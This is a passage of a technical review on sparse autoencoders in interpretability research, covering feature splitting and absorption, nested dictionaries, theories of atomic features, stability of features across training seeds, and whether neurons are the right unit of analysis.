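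Splitting can reveal distinctions that matter to the network. The latent for digits, for example, made further digits less likely as the next token. This makes sense because the software that divides text into tokens would have merged two adjacent digits into one token. Latents do not always divide neatly, and some in a larger dictionary combine parts of several from a smaller one. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features" that a dictionary of unlimited size would return, and that smaller dictionaries summarise this set.

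### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting because the broad latent remains and still appears to have the same meaning. Suppose a network represents "animal" with the direction (1, 0) and "dog" with (0, 1). Of 1,000 tokens, 150 refer to animals other than dogs and produce the vector (1, 0). Another 50 refer to dogs and produce (1, 1), since a dog is also an animal. The remaining 800 produce (0, 0). Two different dictionaries, each with two latents, can reconstruct all of these vectors perfectly.

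| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the animal latent | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of the dog latent | (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Active on "cat" | animal | animal |
| Active on "dog" | animal and dog | dog |
| Total number of activations | 250 | 200 |
| Sum of activations (L1) | 250 | about 221 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

In the second dictionary, the dog latent's direction contains the animal direction, so the animal latent doesn't need to activate on dogs. An encoder can do this by computing "animal" as the first number minus the second, which gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". The second dictionary is sparser by either measure and reconstructs the vectors equally well, so it has the lower loss.

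The animal latent now fires only on animals other than dogs. Someone who sees cats, horses and cows among its strongest inputs will probably label it "animals". The reconstruction still contains the information that a dog is an animal, so later layers receive the same input as before and the change can't be detected from the network's behaviour. Absorption has also made the groups more like k-means clusters, since k-means with three centres would divide these tokens into dogs, other animals and everything else.

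In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) produced absorption in a controlled setting by training an autoencoder with four latents on data built from four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When one feature occurred only together with another, the latent for the more specific feature absorbed the general feature's direction, and the general latent stopped firing when the specific one fired. The two unrelated features were unaffected. Chanin and colleagues also proved that absorption reduces the loss in this kind of hierarchy.

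Researchers studied a latent in Gemma 2 2B that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short", and compared it with a probe for the first letter. A separate latent fires on "short". Its direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's, about a fifth of the general latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off damaged the model's ability to name the first letter of "short" far more than switching off any other latent. After the researchers removed the part of its direction that lay along the probe's, switching it off had little effect. The model was therefore using the same first-letter information on "short", which makes it hard to argue that the general latent was just tracking some narrower property.

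Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model sparse autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of published ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases in which the general latent does not fire at all and a single other latent clearly takes its place. First letters are also unusually easy to test, since anyone can check the right answer for every token. For a property such as deception, there is no comparable set of right answers for finding where a latent has failed to fire.

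### Nested dictionaries

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) changed the loss to discourage absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder, named after Russian nesting dolls, reconstructs each vector several times. In the paper's main experiment, it used the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The loss is the sum of the errors from these reconstructions.

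In the animal example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the animal latent. If that latent does not fire on dogs, the dictionary reconstructs (1, 1) as (0, 0), with a squared error of 2. If the latent fires, the reconstruction is (1, 0) and the error is 1. Over 50 dog tokens, not firing adds 50 to the loss, so absorption now carries a reconstruction penalty.

Bussmann and colleagues tested a Matryoshka autoencoder on Gemma 2 2B with an average of 40 active latents. Its absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK autoencoder. It also used one latent for each first letter, where the ordinary autoencoder used about three. In a small model trained on children's stories, a general latent for female words had stopped firing on "Lily" when the dictionary grew from 300 to 1,000 latents. A Matryoshka dictionary of 25,000 latents kept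 the general latent intact alongside one for "Lily". The Matryoshka reconstructions accounted for 70% of the variance in the activation vectors, compared with 72% for the ordinary autoencoder, and training took about 50% longer.

These are large gains, but the boundaries still depend on a loss and on sizes that the researchers chose. "General" here means useful for reconstructing many vectors, which is not quite the same as broad in meaning. If the smallest dictionary in the animal example has only one latent, the best direction for it is about (0.96, 0.29) rather than (1, 0), which reduces that dictionary's total error from 50 to 35. The general latent therefore tends to include some of "dog". *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that nesting does not guarantee that the same useful features will reappear at another sparsity level or in another training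 run.

### The number of active latents

Absorption needs a hierarchy, but latents can also mix features that are only correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that this happens when too few latents can be active. They built data from five features, of which two were present on average, and started an autoencoder at the correct solution. When they allowed an average of 1.8 active latents instead of 2, training moved it away from that solution. One feature was positively correlated with each of the other four, and the latents for those four all gained a positive component along its direction. When the correlation was negative, they gained a negative component. In a language model, a latent for French poetry might similarly have a small negative component along the direction for Harry Potter.

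The reconstruction error does not reveal the problem. In a second experiment with 50 features, an average of 11 were present at a time. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso allowed only five active latents and compared the trained dictionary with one that contained the 50 true directions. The error was 2.73 for the trained dictionary and 4.88 for the true one. Researchers often judge autoencoders by their error at a given number of active latents, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary. Allowing too many active latents also caused mixing, but many latents remained correct, whereas allowing too few corrupted all of them.

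With real models, nobody knows the true number of features active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest estimating it from the average overlap between the directions in a dictionary, since directions that mix in the same features will be more alike. In their artificial data, the overlap was lowest at the correct number. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active. Classifiers that used only a few latents also worked best when around 200 were active. Many published autoencoders allow fewer than 100 active latents.

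Having 200 active latents isn't right for every purpose. In one case the overlap stayed low over a wide range of settings, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a single setting can be too low for some latents and too high for others. The earlier study by Chanin and colleagues found the cleanest first-letter latents with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of Gemma 2 2B and 50 to 100 in the second half. The evidence that very low settings distort the latents is stronger than the evidence for any particular alternative setting.

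### Evidence against canonical units

Leask and colleagues tested whether dictionaries of different sizes summarise one ideal set of features. If they do, their latents should fit together in an orderly way. The researchers call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They trained eight dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 latents on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI.

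The first method, stitching, transfers latents from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If adding a latent improves the reconstruction, the smaller dictionary lacked that information. If the reconstruction gets worse, both dictionaries already represented the information, and the latent should replace the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary instead. Cosine similarity to the smaller dictionary's latents predicted the outcome fairly well, and latents below about 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction. By that standard, 657 of the latents in the dictionary of 1,536 were new compared with the dictionary of 768. One fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar latents in the smaller dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary was therefore incomplete, not just less specific. Other latents resembled several latents in the smaller dictionary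 at once, which suggested that they were combinations of them.

To test whether the latents in large dictionaries could not be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of the first. This "meta-SAE" had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to represent each of 49,152 directions. It split the direction for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E. In a test on 1,000 latents, a language model used descriptions of the parts to pick the original from five options, and was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

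The parts accounted for about 55% of the variance in the directions. This shows that many latents share components, but each latent may also have a component of its own. In the animal example, a dog direction of (0.71, 0.71) is half "animal" by the same kind of measure, and the other half is a valid "dog" feature. The meta-SAE shows that the Einstein latent is not a pure unit, but it doesn't rule out the existence of a pure Einstein unit.

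Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and choose one that suits the task. Barez and colleagues similarly recommend treating latents as one valid approximate decomposition.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that there is a correct decomposition and that larger dictionaries come closer to it, provided that enough latents can be active. They begin with a postulate. For every input *x*, the network's vector *f*(*x*) satisfies

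*f*(*x*) = *A* *z*(*x*)

Here *A* is a list of *M* directions, where *M* can far exceed the number of dimensions, and *z*(*x*) gives the amount of each feature in the input *x*. No amount is negative, and at most *K* are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that different combinations of *K* features never produce nearly the same vector. Formally, there is a constant γ > 0 such that |*Av*| ≥ γ|*v*| for every list *v* with at most 2*K* nonzero entries. The limit is 2*K* because two combinations of *K* features can differ in up to 2*K* entries.

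The first theorem concerns uniqueness. It assumes that the inputs are rich, meaning that every set of *K* features occurs together and that their strengths vary freely. Under this assumption, any other dictionary that reproduces every vector exactly and has equally distinct directions needs at least *K* active features. If it has the same *M* and *K*, it is the original dictionary in a different order. If it has fewer than *M* features, it must sometimes use at least 2*K* of them at once. Peng and colleagues call the features in the original dictionary atomic.

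A sparse autoencoder can represent blue squares with one latent instead of two if blueness and squareness always occur with equal strength. If they vary independently, one latent cannot reproduce both a strongly blue, faintly square input and a faintly blue, strongly square one, so the autoencoder needs two.

In practice, dictionaries are too small and their reconstructions are imperfect. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs that contain feature *i*, and rank the features from the most to the least common. Let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all features after the *m*-th. If a dictionary of *m* latents has an error within a constant factor of the best possible, it approximately recovers every feature for which

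*p*ᵢ ≥ *C* · *T*(*m*)

where *C* does not depend on the size of the dictionary. As the dictionary grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and rarer features pass the test, while the common ones remain. If someone sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day, a single word for the pair might seem efficient. But that person would then need a way to cancel the sidewalk when describing a tree on its own, so it is better to have two words.

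The guarantee is weak. If a feature's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of features the theorem covers grows only with the square root of *m*, the number of latents. Up to a constant factor, that is 64 features for 4,096 latents and about 360 for 131,072. Simulated dictionaries recovered a much larger proportion.

A third theorem extends the principle to families of one parent feature and two child features. A large enough dictionary will contain latents that fire when the parent is present and latents that fire when each child is present, although their directions may differ from the true ones. From these results, Peng and colleagues derived three predictions:

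- Many features in a small dictionary will also appear in every larger one trained on the same data.
- Dictionaries trained on different data will share the features that are common in both.
- Large enough dictionaries will contain both parents and children, so a parent that disappears through splitting should eventually return.

The last prediction conflicts with the usual view that features only become narrower. Peng and colleagues explain it by comparing latents to molecules made of atomic features. Suppose the atoms are "pet", "dog" and "cat". With one latent for the whole family, the best direction is mostly "pet", and it fires on both dogs and cats. With two, the best directions are "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so neither latent fires on all pets. With three, each atom can have its own latent.

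### Testing the predictions

Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 from Google and llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector so that software can compare texts by meaning. They used 90 million texts for training, and the number of active latents rose from 32 to 128 as dictionary size increased.

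The researchers tested the first prediction by pairing each dictionary's directions one to one with those of every larger dictionary, counting a pair as a match only if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of the directions for the Google model and 69.4% of those for the other model had a match in all five larger dictionaries. When they compared activations instead of directions, the figures were 59.7% and 66.4%. More common features were more likely to persist. Larger dictionaries also kept about as many broad latents as smaller ones and added narrow ones, whereas k-means clusters only became smaller as their number increased.

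To test the second prediction, Peng and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,384 latents on different collections of text, some built from Wikipedia and some not. Between 26% and 59% of the directions matched across pairs of dictionaries. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, at most 15% matched, and typically about 1%. This suggests that the overlap between dictionaries wasn't simply due to similarity between the collections.

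The researchers tested the third prediction with properties whose hierarchy they knew in advance: the first letters of words, the locations of cities and the classification of species. For each property, they picked the latent that detected it best and checked it on new texts. At every level of the hierarchy, average detection was best in one of the two largest dictionaries. Some parents, however, vanished and returned. The table shows how often the best latent for "begins with a" fired on words with four different beginnings.

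| Dictionary size | ah- | ab- | ap- | as- |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle dictionary, separate latents fired instead of the general latent on most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest dictionary also had specific latents, but the general latent fired alongside them.

This is good evidence that splitting is not always permanent. But the figure of about 70% is less informative about absorption, because two latents can count as a match even when absorption has changed one of them. In the animal example, the pure dog direction and the one that has absorbed "animal" have a cosine similarity of 0.71, so they would match. Comparing activations would not reveal the difference either, because an animal latent that fires on all 200 animal tokens and one that misses the 50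 dogs have a correlation of 0.84, well above the 0.7 that Peng and colleagues required. The third test is more informative because it compares latents to known properties instead of to each other.

The vanishing parents also seem to depend less on dictionary size than on the number of active latents. When Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso and suggests another interpretation of the experiments on GPT-2. Leask and colleagues used the same sparsity penalty for all eight dictionaries, so the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionary size grew 128-fold. Their composite latents may therefore be molecules that formed because too few latents could be active. The atomic theory predicts that small dictionaries will lack the rarer features,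 so the gaps they found in small dictionaries do not count against it.

### What the theory assumes

Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and checked the results in Lean, a proof-checking language, so the mathematics is secure. It is not yet known whether real networks meet the theorems' assumptions.

The recovery principle assumes that vectors are exact sums of a few features along fixed directions. Features that are curved or have several dimensions might violate this. It also assumes that the directions are distinct enough. Barez and colleagues think that heavy overlap is probably unavoidable in large language models, in which case several sparse descriptions could fit the same vector. The researcher must also choose the right *K*, and the proof assumes that every input contains exactly *K* features, although simulations suggest some tolerance.

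For absorption, the crucial assumption concerns the strengths of parents and children. When a child feature *j* occurs only together with its parent *i*, one can rewrite their contribution for any number λ (unrelated to the one in the L1 penalty):

*z*ᵢ*a*ᵢ + *z*ⱼ*a*ⱼ = (*z*ᵢ + λ*z*ⱼ)*a*ᵢ + *z*ⱼ(*a*ⱼ − λ*a*ᵢ)

Setting λ to −1 produces absorption. The child's direction becomes *a*ⱼ + *a*ᵢ, and the parent's activation becomes *z*ᵢ − *z*ⱼ, which is zero whenever the two strengths are equal, as they are for the dogs in the example. Peng and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a child can be stronger than its parent. If some token had an "animal" strength of 1 and a "dog" strength of 2, the parent's activation would have to be −1, which a sparse autoencoder does not allow. If parents and children in a real network have nearly fixed relative strengths, absorption remains the sparser solution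 and the theorem does not apply.

Embedding models are also a limited substitute for the inner layers of a language model. They produce one vector for a whole text, whereas an inner layer produces one for every token, which later layers use to predict the next token. A property that matters for only one step, such as the first letter of "short", may contribute much less to a summary of a whole text. The studies of absorption, stitching and nested dictionaries all used inner layers, and Peng and colleagues suggest testing their predictions there next. The most direct test would be to train much larger dictionaries on the layer of Gemma 2 2B that Chanin and colleagues studied, allow more latents to be active, and see whether the latent for words beginning with S fires on "short" again.

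## Does training a sparse autoencoder again give the same features?

Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries that differed in size or training data. A simpler test changes only the random seed, the number that determines the autoencoder's initial weights. If a latent represents something the network really contains, it should reappear when the autoencoder is trained with a different seed. Seed stability is the extent to which this happens.

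### Comparing two dictionaries

Latents can't be matched between training runs by their position in the list, because shuffling them leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Researchers compare their decoder directions instead, and usually count two latents as a match if the cosine similarity is at least 0.7, the threshold Peng and colleagues use.

They also need a rule for choosing the pairs. The best-match rule pairs each latent in the first dictionary with the most similar latent in the second, even if several latents end up with the same partner. One-to-one assignment gives every latent its own partner and maximises the total similarity. The Hungarian algorithm finds this assignment efficiently. The two rules give different pairs for these invented similarities:

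| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 |

Best match pairs both A1 and A2 with B1, and A3 with B3. All three pairs pass the threshold, and B2 has no partner. Under one-to-one assignment, pairing A1 with B1 would leave B2 for A2, for a total similarity of 2.10. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 2.35, so the algorithm chooses those pairs. A1 now has a similarity of only 0.60 and counts as missing, although B1 is almost identical to it.

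Best match can hide that the second dictionary has merged two latents, while one-to-one assignment can break up a good pair. The choice seems to matter little in large dictionaries. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) tried both rules and found that the two sets of matched features had an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets.

### The share of features that return

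In an early study, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with an L1 penalty on GPT-2 Small and found similar directions across two seeds. The directions were no longer similar when they trained autoencoders only to preserve the model's output, which suggests that many different sets of features can produce the same output. They were similar again when the training also required the autoencoders to preserve the activations of later layers.

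Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found much less agreement. They trained two TopK dictionaries of 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. They matched latents between the two with the Hungarian algorithm, once by decoder directions and once by encoder weights. A latent counted as shared only if both matchings paired it with the same latent and both similarities were at least 0.7. 42% of the latents were shared, compared with 30% for dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on the larger Llama 3 8B.

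The similarities fell into two groups, near-identical pairs and poor matches, so the threshold roughly follows a real division. Adding more seeds reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of the latents in a typical one still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these had good labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 in a test of how well it predicted where the latent fired. The similarity between this latent and its assigned partner in another dictionary was 0.10.

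Agreement also depended on the training settings. Larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it, and longer training increased it. Autoencoders with ReLU and an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK autoencoders, even at similar sparsity. This difference helps explain the earlier results on GPT-2.

### Features that almost always or almost never return

Gerasimov and colleagues measured stability for each feature separately. They trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on one layer of GPT-2, with 64 latents active at a time. For each latent *i* in one dictionary, they calculated a reappearance rate:

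*p*ᵢ = (number of other dictionaries with a direction at a similarity of at least 0.7) / 95

The average was about 0.75, but few latents were close to it. About 52% returned in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and another 10% returned in at most 5%. Gerasimov and colleagues call the first group stable and the second unstable.

Unstable features fired on about 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more often responded to spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the labels of unstable features but only 11% of the labels of stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% of unstable labels and 32% of stable ones. A typical unstable feature fired on words beginning with "Tor", and a typical stable feature fired on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. GPT-5 correctly sorted 88 of 100 features into the two classes using only their labels.

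To find out how much the features matter, the researchers switched off random groups of stable or unstable features. They made the unstable groups four times as large because unstable features fire less often. They then measured the quality of the reconstruction and of the model's next-token predictions when it ran on that reconstruction. Switching off unstable features had little effect on either, while switching off the smaller groups of stable features did much more damage. These results are averages over ordinary text, so a feature that fires on one token in 550 could still be important for that token.

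The unstable features had some structure. Individual directions can vary while the space they span stays fixed. Suppose, for example, that a layer's activation vectors are spread evenly around a circle. A dictionary with three directions at 0°, 120° and 240° can rebuild every vector from at most two active latents. So can a dictionary with directions at 60°, 180° and 300°, and by symmetry its loss is the same. The highest cosine similarity between a latent in one dictionary and a latent in the other is cos 60°, or 0.5, so no latent has a match even though both dictionaries span the same plane.

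Gerasimov and colleagues found signs that unstable features in GPT-2 lie in a similar subspace across dictionaries. They estimated how many dimensions each group of feature directions effectively fills, giving little weight to dimensions that the group barely uses. Out of 768 dimensions, the unstable features filled about 450 to 500, while equally large groups of stable features filled about 620. The subspace that best fitted the unstable directions in one dictionary fitted those in other dictionaries almost as well.

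The effect also appeared in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty had their own directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. After retraining, the 80 reappeared almost every time, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though the dictionaries recovered much of the plane.

This shows that a shared subspace can cause instability, but Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that it explains every case. The real subspace also has far more dimensions than a plane. Agreement on 450 of 768 dimensions leaves much uncertain about which directions the network uses.

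### Why 30% and 75% can both be right

The average reappearance rate is the share of latents that have a match in a typical other dictionary, so the 75% for GPT-2 and the 30% for Llama 3 8B measure similar things. But the models differ, and the Llama dictionary was eight times as large. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow.

The matching rules also differ, so a percentage of shared features is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used. Gerasimov and colleagues compared only decoder directions, while Paulo and Belrose also required the encoder weights to match. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) applied both kinds of rule to the same dictionaries, trained on images of handwritten digits. About 48% of the latents had a decoder match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the stricter rule.

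### Whether more data helps

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on small samples of activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's strict rule to match latents. The table shows the share of latents that matched the reference for Gemma 2 2B.

| Training vectors | BatchTopK | ReLU with L1 |
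|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The reconstruction was already close to the reference by 25 million vectors, so good reconstruction is not evidence that the features have settled. Latents also had recognisable partners before they had close matches. At 5 million vectors, the encoder and decoder comparisons gave the same partner for 67% of the BatchTopK latents, but only 2% passed the similarity threshold.

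These percentages may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the latents have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same random weights, in which case some of the similarity existed before training.

More data alone cannot solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues proved that a dictionary trained on a sample will converge to the one trained on all the data if both runs find the best solution and that solution is unique apart from the order of the latents. In the circle example, the solution is not unique, so no amount of data would make one set of directions better than the other. The results on GPT-2 fit this: as Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled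 off at about 8%.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to change the activation rule. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several rules on the same layer of GPT-2. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to reconstruct well at several levels of sparsity.

| Rule | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
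| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

In this comparison, autoencoders trained with the more stable rules reconstruct their inputs less accurately. The stability ranking may not hold in every setting. Brzozowski and Chung (2026) note in *Ablating Archetypes* that Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than L1 in some settings. The results may differ partly because the autoencoders had different numbers of dead latents, which never fire.

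**Weight regularisation** adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. Jedryszek and Crook tried it on TopK autoencoders for Pythia 70M. Among latents still alive after training, the share that passed the strict rule across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. Adding a latent's direction to the model's activations also changed the generated text as expected in 13.0% of trials, up from 6.3%. But only 1,699 of the 16,384 latents in the dictionary used for these trials survived, so the number of shared features grew much less than the percentages suggest, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary without the penalty would do about as well, but did not test this.

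*Archetypal dictionaries* restrict the directions themselves. In *Archetypal SAE* (2025), each direction must be a weighted average of real activation vectors or, in practice, of cluster centres found by k-means. The resulting dictionaries looked very stable across training runs, but Brzozowski and Chung showed that the runs had all started from the same centres, so their directions were identical before training began.

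Brzozowski and Chung trained two archetypal dictionaries from different random starts, and the average distance between them (1 minus the cosine similarity) fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. The distance between two ordinary TopK dictionaries fell further, to 0.17, so the archetypal restriction slowed convergence. In another experiment on Pythia 160M, ordinary dictionaries that started from the same k-means centres ended up closer together than archetypal ones. They also explained 91% of the variance, compared with 76% for the archetypal ones. Brzozowski and Chung used only one set of training settings, so the restriction might still help under others.

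Cosine similarity can be misleadingly high when vectors share a large average component. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but they point in opposite directions once their average, (10, 0), is subtracted. For k-means centres from Pythia 160M, subtracting the average activation vector reduced the mean similarity between centres from 0.36 to almost zero. Without this step, any method that keeps its directions near the average will look stable.

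Brzozowski and Chung's *Aligned Training* (2026) fixes the product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction at one. This made features more stable across seeds for both ReLU and TopK autoencoders, apparently without making reconstruction worse.

Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) extended the idea of Matryoshka autoencoders in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, training the first latent to be useful alone, the first two to be useful together, and so on. On Gemma 2 2B, roughly the first 1,000 to 2,000 latents were more stable than in Matryoshka dictionaries, but later ones were less stable, and average stability over all 4,096 was lower. Reconstruction was slightly worse, and training took more compute.

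Wang and colleagues proved that their method recovers the true features in the right order, but only for directions as distinct as Peng and colleagues' theorems require. Three features in one plane violate that condition if two can be active together, so the theorem does not cover the kind of instability that the circle illustrates.

Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled features from several dictionaries trained with different seeds. They removed near-duplicate directions, kept the 16,384 that recurred most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It had far fewer unstable features than an ordinary dictionary and explained about as much variance. Its labels scored slightly better, but it did slightly worse in two tests of targeted intervention. The main drawback is having to train several dictionaries to obtain one. Pooling also favours features that are easy to find repeatedly,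 so it may miss rare but important ones.

### Does instability mean that a feature is not real?

Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to divide activation space, not a complete list of the features a model uses. Concluding that a particular feature is unreal because it did not return after retraining goes further, and whether that is justified depends on why the feature did not return.

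An unstable latent may just fit noise. To see what this would look like, Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Stable features almost disappeared, even though many latents still received plausible labels. In the trained GPT-2, however, noise seems unlikely to explain all the unstable features, since they occupied similar subspaces across runs. When the researchers trained their pooled dictionary further, some of its latents also moved to less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions helped with reconstruction.

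A second possibility is that several sets of directions describe one subspace equally well. In that case the subspace is real, but a label for a single latent partly reflects chance in the training run. The network may still use particular directions within that subspace, however. In the artificial data, the 20 features in the plane were built into the data, but the autoencoder failed to isolate them. Gerasimov and colleagues partly recovered them by subtracting the stable features from the activation vectors and clustering what remained. This relied on knowing how many features to look for, which nobody knows for a real model.

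Poor agreement across seeds is not, on its own, evidence that the dictionaries are different but equally valid decompositions. Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar (2026), in *PHYSSAE*, interpreted their dictionaries this way after finding that only 1–2% of directions matched above 0.7 across seeds in networks that solve physics equations. However, the average similarity of matched pairs was only 0.33 to 0.37. Noise could produce much the same result, since best matches between random directions would average about 0.27 in a space and dictionary of that size.

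Runs may also differ because the dictionary is too small to hold every feature. Suppose a layer has six equally important features and each run has room for a random four. Every latent would be correct, but it would appear in only two-thirds of the other runs. Pooling a few runs would recover all six features. The chance that a given latent is missing from eight other runs would be only 1 in 6,561. For dictionary size to explain the 35% of latents that Paulo and Belrose found in just one of nine dictionaries, a vast number of rare features would have to be competing for space.

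Enlarging the dictionary can make features more or less stable, which suggests that lack of space is not always the main problem. Gerasimov and colleagues found that quadrupling the dictionary reduced the share of unstable features from 22% to 9% in an early layer of GPT-2 but increased it from 6% to 47% in a middle layer of Pythia 160M. The additional features in a larger dictionary tend to be rarer, so the same training data may determine them less precisely.

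A feature's stability across training runs also doesn't prove that it is real. Absorption lowers the loss, so independent runs are likely to produce the same error. For example, an "animal" latent that does not fire on dogs could appear in every dictionary.

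## Is the right unit a neuron, a direction or a larger region?

Retraining a sparse autoencoder can show whether it finds the same direction again, but not whether a direction is the right unit. Some researchers now argue for returning to single neurons, while others think many features are planes or curved surfaces that no single direction can capture.

Neurons have the advantage of already being part of the network. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, researchers mostly study the neurons in blocks called MLPs, which process each token separately. The network applies a nonlinear function to each of these neurons individually, so their axes matter to the computation in a way that arbitrary directions do not. The case for neurons depends on whether a short description can capture what each one does. A direction is a better unit if it isolates a property that no neuron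 isolates and the network uses that direction. A larger region is better if its parts make sense only together. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) treats descriptions based on these different units as compatible accounts at different scales, but they can still imply different numbers of features.

### The return to neurons

In 2023, neurons looked like a poor unit of analysis. When Bricken and colleagues had a person rate neurons in a small language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. That year, researchers at OpenAI had GPT-4 write short explanations for the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2. According to *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 5,203 of the explanations (1.7%) captured more than half of the variance in the neuron's activation.

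Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the AI company Goodfire, has since changed position. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of Inception v1 had been easy to interpret. After Cammarata improved the architecture without changing the model's size or training data, 99–100% of them were. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but still did not mix unrelated things.

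Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron comes to detect things related to what it first detected. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Connections like this are easy to find after the fact, since a chain of small steps can link almost any two topics. Cammarata's observations of neurons during training are better evidence, because a later extension should appear after the original.

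The essay estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. Neurons in many current models compute two weighted sums of their input, *g* and *u*, and output

*a* = σ(*g*) × *u*

where σ(*g*) is close to *g* when *g* is large and close to zero when *g* is very negative. The output can therefore be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on *u*. The neuron adds a fixed vector multiplied by *a* to the block's output, so its two poles push in opposite directions. Even this way of counting splits each neuron into two units.

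### Subcircuits and modes

Cammarata called the essay a working hypothesis. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested it in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. The MLP blocks in such a model contain many small networks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. The researchers named three results that would have counted against neurons as the right unit. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, the inputs that activate them most strongly might not fit any short description, or the descriptions might be too vague to predict when the neurons fire.

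Setting the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations to zero on each pass through the model raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from activations above the 97th percentile of its range or below the 3rd.

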